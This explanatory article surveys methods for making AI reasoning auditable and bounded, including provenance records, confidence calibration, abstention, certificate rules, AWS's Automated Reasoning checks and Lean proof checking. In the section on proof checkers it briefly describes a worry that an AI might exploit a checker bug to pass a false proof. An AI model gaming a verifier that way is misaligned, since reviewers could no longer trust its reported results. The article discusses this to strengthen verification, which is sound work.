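# Auditable and bounded AI reasoning: traceable assumptions, measured uncertainty and declining to answer outside a validated domain

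## What does it mean for AI reasoning to be auditable and bounded?

Auditable and bounded reasoning is a design goal for AI systems, especially those that run on language models. Reasoning is auditable when an outsider can check how the system reached a conclusion. A system is bounded when it answers only inside its validated domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which people have tested it and accepted its use. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many partial methods for this, from formats for recording assumptions to statistical rules for when a system should decline to answer.

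### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer combines information from different positions in the text and computes new vectors. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, for instance, take a prompt's activation to be the vector that leaves a chosen layer at the prompt's last position. At the end of the stack the network computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

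pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds.

A language model's probability for a token measures how likely that token is to come next, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true. Suppose the text so far reads "The recommended dose is" and the model gives the token "100" a probability of 0.9. Reliable sources in the training text may have stated that dose many times, or 100 may just be the sort of number that often follows such a phrase. The reader sees the same words either way. Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE* that choosing likely tokens cannot by itself separate well-supported conclusions from familiar wording, unless something in the system represents the evidence explicitly. They accept that researchers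 have found real structure inside trained models, including signs of planning ahead, but argue that the training objective does not certify any of it. Common training and testing practices also reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so models usually state their guesses as confidently as everything else.

Readers are poor judges of how reliable a model's answers are. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In an account from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap". The gap narrowed when the team adjusted the explanations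 to match the models' internal confidence, so that internal confidence contains some information about reliability that the default explanations leave out. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw only the model's answer agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time and with right ones 67%. The experimenters had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and they do not expect people to agree with wrong answers more often than right ones in general.

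### Two aims that can come apart

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an assistant that answers questions about drug doses for adults, and its pharmacists have tested it only on adult patients. A nurse asks for the dose for a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg. The adult dose of the drug is 350 mg for a 70 kg patient, or 5 mg per kilogram, and the assistant replies "100 mg". The arithmetic is correct, but the dose is correct only if children need the same amount of this drug per kilogram as adults, and the hospital's tests didn't include children.

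The assistant could be fully auditable and still give the nurse a child's dose scaled from an adult's. Its log might show the source of the adult dose, the assumption that doses scale with weight, and both steps of the calculation. A pharmacist reading the log would spot the doubtful assumption in seconds, but the nurse would already have the dose. Another version of the assistant could be bounded without being auditable. It would check the age field, decline every question about a patient under 18, and do well on adults in testing, but keep no records. This version would not give the child a wrong dose, but if it gave one to an adult, nobody could find out whether the handbook was out of date or the model had misread the patient's weight.

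*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws much the same distinction by listing "explanation accuracy" and "knowledge limits" as separate principles. Explanation accuracy concerns whether the stated reasons match the process that produced the output. It is independent of whether the output is right, so a system can recommend the correct dose and still give a false account of how it was calculated. Knowledge limits concern when a system should answer. The report describes two ways to exceed them, using the example of a program that identifies bird species. The program may be given a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or a photograph of a bird that is too blurry for it to identify with enough confidence.

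Auditing takes more than a plausible explanation. Specialists call an explanation faithful when it reports what actually caused the answer, but readers cannot tell from the text whether it does. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which users who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. Logs have weaknesses too, because a log can be incomplete even when there is proof that nobody altered it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that people can check a claim about an AI system only if they have fixed in advance the policy, its scope, the records that would settle the matter, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. Even then, a record that only the audited party writes cannot establish that nothing is missing. *Auditable Claims about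 AI Agents* (2026) raises the open questions of whether a missing entry should ever count as a violation and who should bear the uncertainty.

### The five proposed parts

Designs that pursue both aims draw on five parts. The first is a set of written definitions that state what the task's terms mean and where the domain ends. For the dose assistant, "adult" might mean a patient aged 18 or over on the day of the question. Without such a definition, nobody can say whether a 17-year-old who weighs 80 kg falls within the domain.

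Recorded assumptions are what the system took for granted in reaching an answer, such as normal kidney function or a dose that scales with weight. A provenance record lists these assumptions along with the sources, the model version and the steps. Chang and Chang propose a format for this record, called TRACE, with an operating rule that the system may not store a memory or approve a plan until the record exists. They compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft, and TRACE likewise does not change the model's accuracy.

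In causal tracing, researchers change selected activations inside the network and check whether the answer changes. If the assistant's explanation for a dose cites the patient's age, but changing the activations that represent the age doesn't change the dose, there is good reason to doubt the explanation.

Measured uncertainty means attaching a confidence score to each answer, and abstaining means declining to answer because the system cannot answer reliably or the question is out of scope. Chang and Chang use a made-up flood rescue, on which they ran no experiment, to illustrate why a system may need a separate check on the domain even when it has a good confidence score. A predictive model assigns high confidence to a route, but other scores show that conditions are out of distribution, meaning drawn from a different source than the model's data. The record blocks the plan, the system requests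 a drone observation, and a different route is approved.

### Confidence, ignorance and chance

A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose the dose assistant gives ten answers and marks each 80% confident. If its confidence is calibrated, about eight should be right. If only five are right, it looks overconfident by 30 percentage points. But ten answers are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated system would still get five or fewer right about 3% of the time. Real tests therefore use hundreds or thousands of answers.

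Calibration is also a property of a group of answers, which is important for bounded systems. Suppose eight of the ten questions concerned adults and the assistant got them all right, while the other two concerned children and it got both wrong. Its 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated over all ten questions but useless for the two about children. The score also cannot show which answers within a group are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study in which, for this reason, displaying confidence scores calibrated users' trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

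Asking a model how sure it is introduces a further bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, every model gave higher confidence to an answer presented as its own than to one that came from the user. The increase averaged 26.8% when models expressed confidence in words, and the higher scores were no better calibrated.

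A model's confidence can be low because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty). More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a model that learned mostly from English and then has to work in a language with little training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, since no extra training data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% probability. In the hospital, two similar adults may respond differently to the same dose however good the data are. The child's dose is a gap in the assistant's knowledge, which a paediatric handbook and a new round of tests might close. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason for the assistant to decline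 to answer and learn more. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, it can answer honestly with a range or a probability.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in language. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies ambiguous questions as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, but concedes that nobody can fully separate the two. Yet if the nurse forgets to give the patient's age, asking for it removes the ambiguity. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split a useful starting point but too crude for language models.

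Abstaining also differs from a safety refusal, although the two can look alike. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because it is harmful, and Lim and colleagues note that it may do so even when it is capable of complying. They reserve abstention for cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, such as when evidence is missing or the question has a false premise. The assistant should abstain when the nurse asks about the six-year-old. If someone asks which dose would kill a patient without leaving a trace, it should refuse, even if it could answer well. An evaluator who counts both as "declined" learns little about whether the system stays within its domain.

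### A certificate for every assertion

Jülich (2026) combines these parts into a single condition in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, arguing that in high-stakes uses such as elections, credit and medical triage, a system should assert or deny a claim only when it can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". Jülich adapts the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that asserting a mathematical statement requires a construction that establishes it.

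The certificate names a claim and supplies a witness, meaning evidence that an auditor can recheck, such as a numerical bound. It also states the assumptions, the scope, the provenance, the date of the public record and the version of the model. In the simplest case the system computes a score s for how well the record supports the claim, and an institution has set a threshold τ that the score must reach. The system shows that s lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. Then:

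- if ℓ ≥ τ, the status is Asserted;
- if u < τ, the status is Denied;
- in every other case, the status is Undetermined.

Jülich gives the example of a fictional minister whom journalists accuse of corruption over oil leases, and sets the threshold τ at 0.7. Early press reports give bounds of 0.42 and 0.81. These lie on either side of 0.7, so the claim's status under the certificate rule is Undetermined. A conventional system might compress the same reports into a single score of 0.73 and reply that corruption is likely. A congressional report then moves the bounds to 0.76 and 0.84, and a system using the certificate rule may assert the claim. If the report had instead cleared the minister, with bounds of 0.12 and 0.29, the system could have denied the claim.

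A November 2026 revision drops the overall score and splits the allegation into conditions that each need their own support. One condition is that the payment was worth at least $500,000. With a valuation between $300,000 and $800,000, that condition remains unresolved. The revision rightly makes the allegation harder to deny, because failing to find proof of corruption is no longer enough to conclude that there was none.

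Jülich uses a short proof to explain why a system should have a third status, "Undetermined", even though most users want a yes or a no. Suppose a system always returns Asserted or Denied and backs every verdict with a sound certificate. Anyone could then settle any question in its scope by running the system and checking the certificate, so the system is a complete decision procedure for that scope. Many real questions have no such procedure available. A designer who rules out "Undetermined" must therefore narrow the scope or let some verdicts through without a certificate.

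The rule is stricter about some of the five parts than others. Definitions must be public, and institutions rather than the model must set the scope and the threshold. If a mandatory field in the recorded assumptions is missing or an auditor cannot verify it, the model may output only Undetermined. Auditors must also control the checking procedure or share control of it, which partly addresses the problem of a log that only the audited party writes. The rule requires very little causal tracing, since a certificate can show that the evidence supports a claim even if the model reached that claim by a different route.

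The proposal depends most on measured uncertainty, which is also where it is furthest from practice. It calls for bounds that provably contain the score. Methods that compute such bounds layer by layer produce intervals that widen with depth, and Jülich concedes that for large language models they become too wide to support a decision. One substitute is conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate within a bound. This guarantee applies to the rate over many cases, so it is weaker than a proof about a particular patient.

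Finally, the system must abstain, and give a code for the reason, when evidence is missing, the question is out of scope, the bounds are too loose to decide, or the search runs out of computing budget. The nurse's question would get the out-of-scope code even if 100 mg happened to be the right dose. Jülich expects frequent abstentions and sees dangers in them. A vendor could narrow the scope to keep hard cases out of its figures. Frustrated users may go back to a fluent chatbot with no such rule, and groups poorly represented in the data may get "Undetermined" more often than others. Jülich therefore wants abstentions counted by group and a guaranteed route to a human decision. That route matters most for the six-year-old, who still needs a dose.

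## Can definitions and scope be written so that a machine can enforce them?

Jülich's certificate rule works only if somebody has written the definitions and the scope in a form a program can apply. Engineers do this by translating ordinary sentences into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which translates company policies in this way. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the method with a rule about parental leave.

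### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a staff handbook contains the sentence "Full-time employees who have worked here for more than 12 months can take parental leave." The concepts in the sentence become variables, each with a type and a description. The variable `isFullTime` is either true or false, and so is `eligible`. The variable `tenureMonths` is a whole number, and its description specifies complete months of continuous employment, so that two years count as 24. The sentence becomes a formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "if… then":

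(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligible

An employee tells her company's chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot says yes. A language model then translates the exchange into the same variables. Her facts become the premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the chatbot's answer becomes the claim, `eligible = true`.

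The next step uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas all true and can prove when none exist. To test the claim, the solver adds its opposite, `eligible = false`, to the rule and the premises, then looks for values that satisfy all of them. There are none, because she is full-time and 18 is more than 12, so the rule makes `eligible` true. The claim therefore follows from the rule and the premises, and the verdict is Valid.

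Other exchanges lead to different verdicts. In the table, M stands for the rules, P for the premises, C for the claim, ¬ for "not" and ⊨ for "entails".

| Employee's facts | Chatbot's answer | Logical result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | No | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Invalid |
| Full-time, length of service not given | Yes | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Satisfiable |
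| Both full-time and part-time | Yes | M ⊨ ¬P | Impossible |

"Satisfiable" means the answer might be right. The employee is eligible if she has worked there for 18 months, but not necessarily if she has worked there for six. The service returns one scenario of each kind, which the chatbot can use to choose what to ask.

The formula also has a gap that is easy to miss. It makes long-serving staff eligible but leaves everyone else's eligibility open. If the chatbot tells an employee of three months that she can take leave, most people would call the answer wrong, but the verdict is only Satisfiable. To rule the answer out, the company needs a second formula, eligible ⇒ (isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), the research paper behind the service, lists an almost identical answer as an example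 of Invalid. People naturally read "after a year" as "only after a year", but a solver applies that restriction only if a formula includes it.

The hospital with the dose assistant could write its scope in the same way, with a variable `ageYears` and a rule that permits a dose only if `ageYears ≥ 18`. The reply "100 mg" for the six-year-old would then be Invalid, even if the arithmetic were correct. If the nurse gave only the patient's weight, 20 kg, the verdict would be Satisfiable because no formula connects weight to age. The assistant should then ask for the patient's age.

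### How Amazon's service builds and applies a policy

A company starts by uploading a document. A language model splits it into passages and translates each one into variables and formulas, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. AWS calls this set of rules a policy. Software checks the draft for contradictory rules and unused variables. The company's experts then read it, either as formulas or as English sentences, which are built from fixed templates so that a language model can't misdescribe a rule at this step. The experts also write test questions with the verdicts they expect.

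Since February 2026, reviewers of AWS's Automated Reasoning policies have been able to trace rules and variables back to the original document (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). The service displays the document as numbered statements, each next to the rules it supports. Once the experts are satisfied, they save a numbered version that nobody can edit, and the service can check answers against it while they keep revising the draft. A Valid verdict includes identifiers for the policy version and the rules that prove it, so if a rule later changes, people can look up which conclusions relied on it.

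The company translates its handbook once, but language models must translate every new conversation. To guard against mistakes, the service has several models translate the same text independently, and a solver then checks whether the translations are logically equivalent. Suppose an employee mentions "two years" of service and the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't specify a unit. Two models might set the variable to 24 and a third to 2, an error that AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns about. The first reading would score 2/3 and the second 1/3. AWS calls this a confidence score, although it measures how far the models agree on what a sentence means rather than the chance that the answer is right.

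The default threshold in the paper is 3/3, so here the service would abstain. It returns the verdict "translation ambiguous", with the two competing readings and a scenario in which their results differ. The company can then improve the description, or the chatbot can ask the employee what she meant. But if all three models had chosen 2, the score would have been 1.0, and the solver would have reasoned correctly from the mistaken premise that the employee had two months' service.

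A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The verdict could be Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service would probably list the phrase as untranslated, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning. The service also can't detect off-topic answers, because it ignores text unrelated to the policy. It only returns verdicts, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer.

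Rules are easier to enforce on an AI agent's actions than on sentences, because a tool call already consists of named fields, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model turns an agent's written instructions into rules, and a separate program applies them to the agent's actions at runtime. Ordinary software checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, but a language model still judges whether they match the instructions. AWS has since announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within limits their company has written (Faisal, *AWS re:Invent*, 1 December 2026).

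### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS launched the service in August 2025 with a claim of "up to 99% verification accuracy", in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The February 2026 announcement changed this to "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The closest figure in the research paper is for what An and colleagues call soundness:

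soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved as Valid) / (all answers checked)

Their test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and assembled 186 that the system should not approve, most of them made by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, without anyone first correcting the automatically written rules.

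When three translations all had to agree, the system approved 10 wrong answers, for a soundness of 99.4%. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct ones. The other 962 (85%) received other verdicts, and the paper's count does not separate those the system left undecided from those it wrongly called Invalid. The system's accuracy, in the usual sense of the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

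A program that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. A customer who receives a Valid verdict will care more about how often such verdicts are wrong:

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
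| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree, no solver | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |

The full system is the most reliable of the three, but its lead is smaller than it looks from the soundness figures, because much of its advantage over the language-model judges comes from approving fewer than half as many answers. It also lists the rules behind each verdict in a form that a program can recheck, which the judges can't do.

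An and colleagues argue that the caution is justified because a chatbot can revise an answer or pass the question to a person. In tests on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers labelled Valid from 9% to 46%, although the system itself assigned the labels. They also warn that answers altered by formula may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

Correcting the rules by hand helped more. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours revising the rules. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The study is small, and the revisers had already run about two-thirds of the test items while they worked.

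### Proofs that nobody has to read in full

Mathematics suits this kind of checking best because its terms already have exact definitions. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks every step. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it without anyone having read it all.

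The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added axiom that assumes the result.

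Checkers can have bugs too. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them, including in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner has never seen one do so unasked. Breitner supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof depends on the consistency of set theory, and Lean's official kernel checked it. So readers still have to trust a few small programs rather than 17 million lines.

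People still have to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about two dozen lines in the statements of the Riemann hypothesis and some related theorems. The central one says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the function is zero at −2. An early version omitted the exception for 1, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it about −0.977. If that number had been 0, the early version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have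 worded it to suit the proof.

Other theorems are much harder to audit. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept no proof of it, which would expose the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code might assume so. A statement can also be very long. For the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the definitions alone take about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had met nobody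 who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

### Errors that a solver cannot find

Company policies are harder to formalise than mathematics because nobody has settled in advance what their words mean. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, security certificates from both sides, or certificates plus a signed token that authorises payments. Each translation is sensible, but they let different requests through.

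Choosing the most popular translation can produce a rule too weak to guarantee what the sentence means, as it did in 25% of 20 AWS cases that experts judged. Acar and Goldweber instead have a solver arrange the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. A language model starts with a strict formula that satisfies the sentence and moves to the next one only if it judges that the extra cases allowed would still satisfy the sentence. If it wrongly rejects a step, the search stops early and the rule is stricter than necessary. Only wrongly accepting a step can let a violation through. The method was safe in all 20 cases, but in a further 152 the researchers found at least three unsafe choices. Their proof of safety assumes that the model never wrongly accepts a step, which nobody has proved.

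A translation into logic can also be tested by translating it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a sentence into logic, translate the logic back into English, formalise that English and use a formal tool to compare the two formulas. If the formulas disagree, some step went wrong. Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation, but a model could make the same mistake twice.

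Vague terms are a different problem, because there may be no exact meaning to recover. Suppose a lease requires "reasonable notice" before a landlord enters. An engineer could create a true-or-false variable, `noticeIsReasonable`, but then a language model has to decide what is reasonable each time it translates a case, and the solver simply uses that judgement. Or the engineer could write `noticeHours ≥ 24`. A machine can enforce that, but it is a new rule, and a court might well accept two hours' notice for a burst pipe. Even texts without vague terms can lack the necessary concepts. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into formulas about sequences of events, found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalising driving law. It also reports removing 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

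Rules can also be precise and consistent but wrong. Suppose the employer meant that 12 full months were enough for parental leave, but both formulas use "more than 12". The chatbot turns down an employee who asks after exactly 12 months in the job, and the solver certifies the refusal as Valid. Contradictions are easier to catch. In the Ryanair study, one rule denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers denied boarding. A question about denied boarding returned the result Impossible, along with both rules. But the airline's text left open whether passengers who flew after a five-hour delay were entitled to a refund. No solver could settle that, so someone at the airline had to decide.

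Defenders of these methods reply that people can at least look for the errors. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies the approach to computer programs, concedes that its translations have no formal guarantee but notes that users can review them for places where they misrepresent the program. This is a good reply, because a wrong threshold in a policy is a single numbered line with a link to its source, and correcting it fixes every later answer that depends on it, whereas a language model contains no such line to correct. *Position* (2026) adds that replacing the solver with a language-model judge would make the final check probabilistic too.

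People who can inspect a rule still may not understand it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested how well people review changes to rules about who may use a company's cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without the tool being tested and 93% of the time with it. The tool summarised in readable form which requests a policy allows. Size is another obstacle. An and colleagues' software turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS advises customers to begin with a single section of a document, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones.

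## How is a conclusion tied to the assumptions behind it?

With AWS's service, a company that changes a rule can look up the verdicts that relied on it. Researchers developed a general method for tracking such dependencies in the 1970s and 1980s. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records what each conclusion depends on, so that software can identify which conclusions still hold after someone withdraws an assumption. Jon Doyle published an influential version in 1979, and de Kleer introduced the assumption-based version in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986). De Kleer divides a reasoning system into a problem solver, which draws the inferences, and a TMS, which only records them.

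### Labels and environments

Doyle's system stores each conclusion with its immediate reasons. If C came from A and B, the entry for C points to A and B, and the software follows these pointers back to find the underlying assumptions. De Kleer's version finds the assumptions in advance. It gives each conclusion a label, which is a list of sets of assumptions, called environments, that are each enough to derive the conclusion.

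Suppose the hospital's dose assistant concludes that an adult patient should get 350 mg. Call this conclusion C. Three assumptions bear on it:

- A1: the patient weighs 70 kg;
- A2: the right dose is 5 mg per kilogram;
- A3: the ward's standing order for 350 mg covers this patient.

A1 and A2 together lead to C, and so does A3 alone, which gives the label

label(C) = { {A1, A2}, {A3} }

C holds as long as the hospital still accepts every assumption in at least one of these environments. The pharmacist withdraws A2 because the manufacturer has revised the dose, and then withdraws A3 because the standing order has expired.

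| Assumptions still accepted | Environments that hold | Does C stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | {A1, A2} and {A3} | Yes |
| A1, A3 | {A3} | Yes |
| A1 | None | No |

After C loses its support, the right dose may still be 350 mg, but the system no longer has a reason to conclude that. If the pharmacist later restores A2, the system can conclude C again without any new calculation, because C's label never changed.

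The system builds the labels of later conclusions from the labels of earlier ones. Let D be "give 350 mg without a kidney test first", which needs both C and A4, the assumption that the patient has no kidney disease. Adding A4 to each of C's environments gives D the label { {A1, A2, A4}, {A3, A4} }. Suppose someone then notices that the standing order covers only patients with kidney disease, so A3 and A4 can't both be true. The system records {A3, A4} as a contradiction, or "nogood", and deletes every environment that contains it, which leaves D with only {A1, A2, A4}.

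A correct label leaves out contradictory environments and those with unnecessary assumptions, but it must include every other environment that supports the conclusion. Labels can therefore become very large, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ subsets. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 intermediate steps, and each step can be supported by either of its own two assumptions. One assumption per step is enough, so the 40 assumptions produce a label with 2²⁰ environments, more than a million. Storing only the immediate reasons avoids this growth, but the software then has to trace them back to the assumptions whenever someone asks.

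### From a changed source to a list of answers to recheck

A language model produces text without a list of reasons that a TMS could store, so the software around it has to record the exact version of anything that could have changed the answer, including the documents, rules, model, prompt and thresholds. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) requires every AI-generated statement to carry the versions of the model and prompt template, identifiers for the retrieved passages, and any human edits.

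The hospital's records for one afternoon might look like this:

| Answer | Handbook entry | Scope rules | Model and prompt | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug X, edition 3 | Version 2 | Model 4, prompt 7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Drug X, edition 3 | Version 2 | Model 4, prompt 7 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Drug Y, edition 3 | Version 2 | Model 4, prompt 7 | 0.97 |

If edition 4 changes the entry for drug X, a search returns answers 1 and 2. If the hospital raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, only answer 2 needs review. If the model is replaced, the search correctly returns every answer, but this doesn't help anyone decide which to review first.

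The search can also miss answers affected by new entries. If edition 4 adds an entry warning against combining X with another drug, no old answer links to it, because the entry did not exist when those answers were given. To find the affected answers, the hospital would have to rerun the old questions with the new handbook and compare the new answers with the old ones.

### Links the software records and links the model declares

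A recheck list is reliable only if the links behind it are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and sorted links by their source. The software running the agent records instrumented links as it runs, for instance when it puts a handbook passage into the prompt. A person or another model adds inferred links later, by judging that the passage supports the answer. The model itself supplies declared links, such as a citation in its reply. Wang and colleagues rate declared links the weakest, because a cited passage may not support the claim and the model may not have used it. They also treat a model's written reasoning as a declaration.

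The survey defines nine relations that a link can express:

| Relations | What the link means | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Update | A step read, produced or replaced an item | Usually from the software's log |
| Derive | One text is a reworking of another | Compare the two texts |
| Trigger, Depend-on | Without this item, a step would not have happened or would have gone differently | Usually by rerunning the step without it |
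| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Evidence backs a claim, conflicts with it or makes it unusable | A judgement about the content |

A false entry in an agent's memory can influence an action without supporting it. A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given anyway. The Use links are the safest basis for a recheck list because they catch every answer whose prompt contained the passage, though they also include some answers that it never affected. A list built from citations would miss any answer that the passage influenced without being cited.

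Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to outcome. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked their coding, so they may have missed exceptions.

### Making the record a condition of acting

TRACE, the format from Chang and Chang, goes beyond links and gives each part of an argument its own field. The fields fall into six groups. For the nurse's question about the six-year-old, a record might contain entries like these:

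| Group | Some of its fields | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Claim text, claim type | "100 mg is the right dose"; causal |
| Anatomy | Premises, warrants, defeaters | 20 kg and 5 mg per kg; doses scale with weight; children may process the drug differently |
| Evidence | Evidence, source credibility, criticisms | Adult handbook entry; reliable for adults; no paediatric source |
| Causal | Rung, identifiability status, missing evidence | Intervention; adult data can't settle it; paediatric trials |
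| Outcome | Final status, failed gates, repair | Defer; evidence gate; consult a paediatric handbook |
| Infrastructure | Schema and policy versions, provenance, revision history, consumer actions | Version numbers and sources; no revisions; dose withheld |

A warrant is the often unstated premise that connects the evidence to the claim, and a defeater is a fact that would undermine the claim. A claim's rung on the ladder of causation shows whether it is about a correlation, the effect of an action, or what would have happened otherwise. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

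Under TRACE's operating rule, the record must contain a verdict before the system makes any lasting change. The storage service rejects invalid records and lists the constraints they violate. Nobody may edit a stored record, so corrections are saved as new revisions. A program that acts on records must refuse versions it doesn't recognise, treat an incomplete record as a reason not to act, and add its own decision to the record. The verdict covers only how well the evidence supports the claim, so a hospital could require more support for a dose than for a line in a leaflet.

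One objection is that a language model fills in many of the fields in Chang and Chang's own procedure for writing records, so an unreliable system documents itself. They reply that each entry is in a defined field where other checks can test it, and that researchers must measure how reliable the entries are. This reply is more convincing about the form of the entries than their substance, because software can reject an empty warrant field more easily than a plausible but false warrant. TRACE is still only a design. The planned tests would compare Chang and Chang's eight-stage procedure with a single model call that writes the whole record at once.

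Moghaddam proposes a similar gate using argument graphs, in which claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties are separate nodes joined by links. A language model drafts the graph. An ordinary program then admits it to the official record only if it passes five checks:

- every claim links to evidence or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve;
- the evidence comes from authorised sources;
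- all the required sub-claims are present;
- no claims conflict unless the graph shows the conflict openly;
- the provenance is complete.

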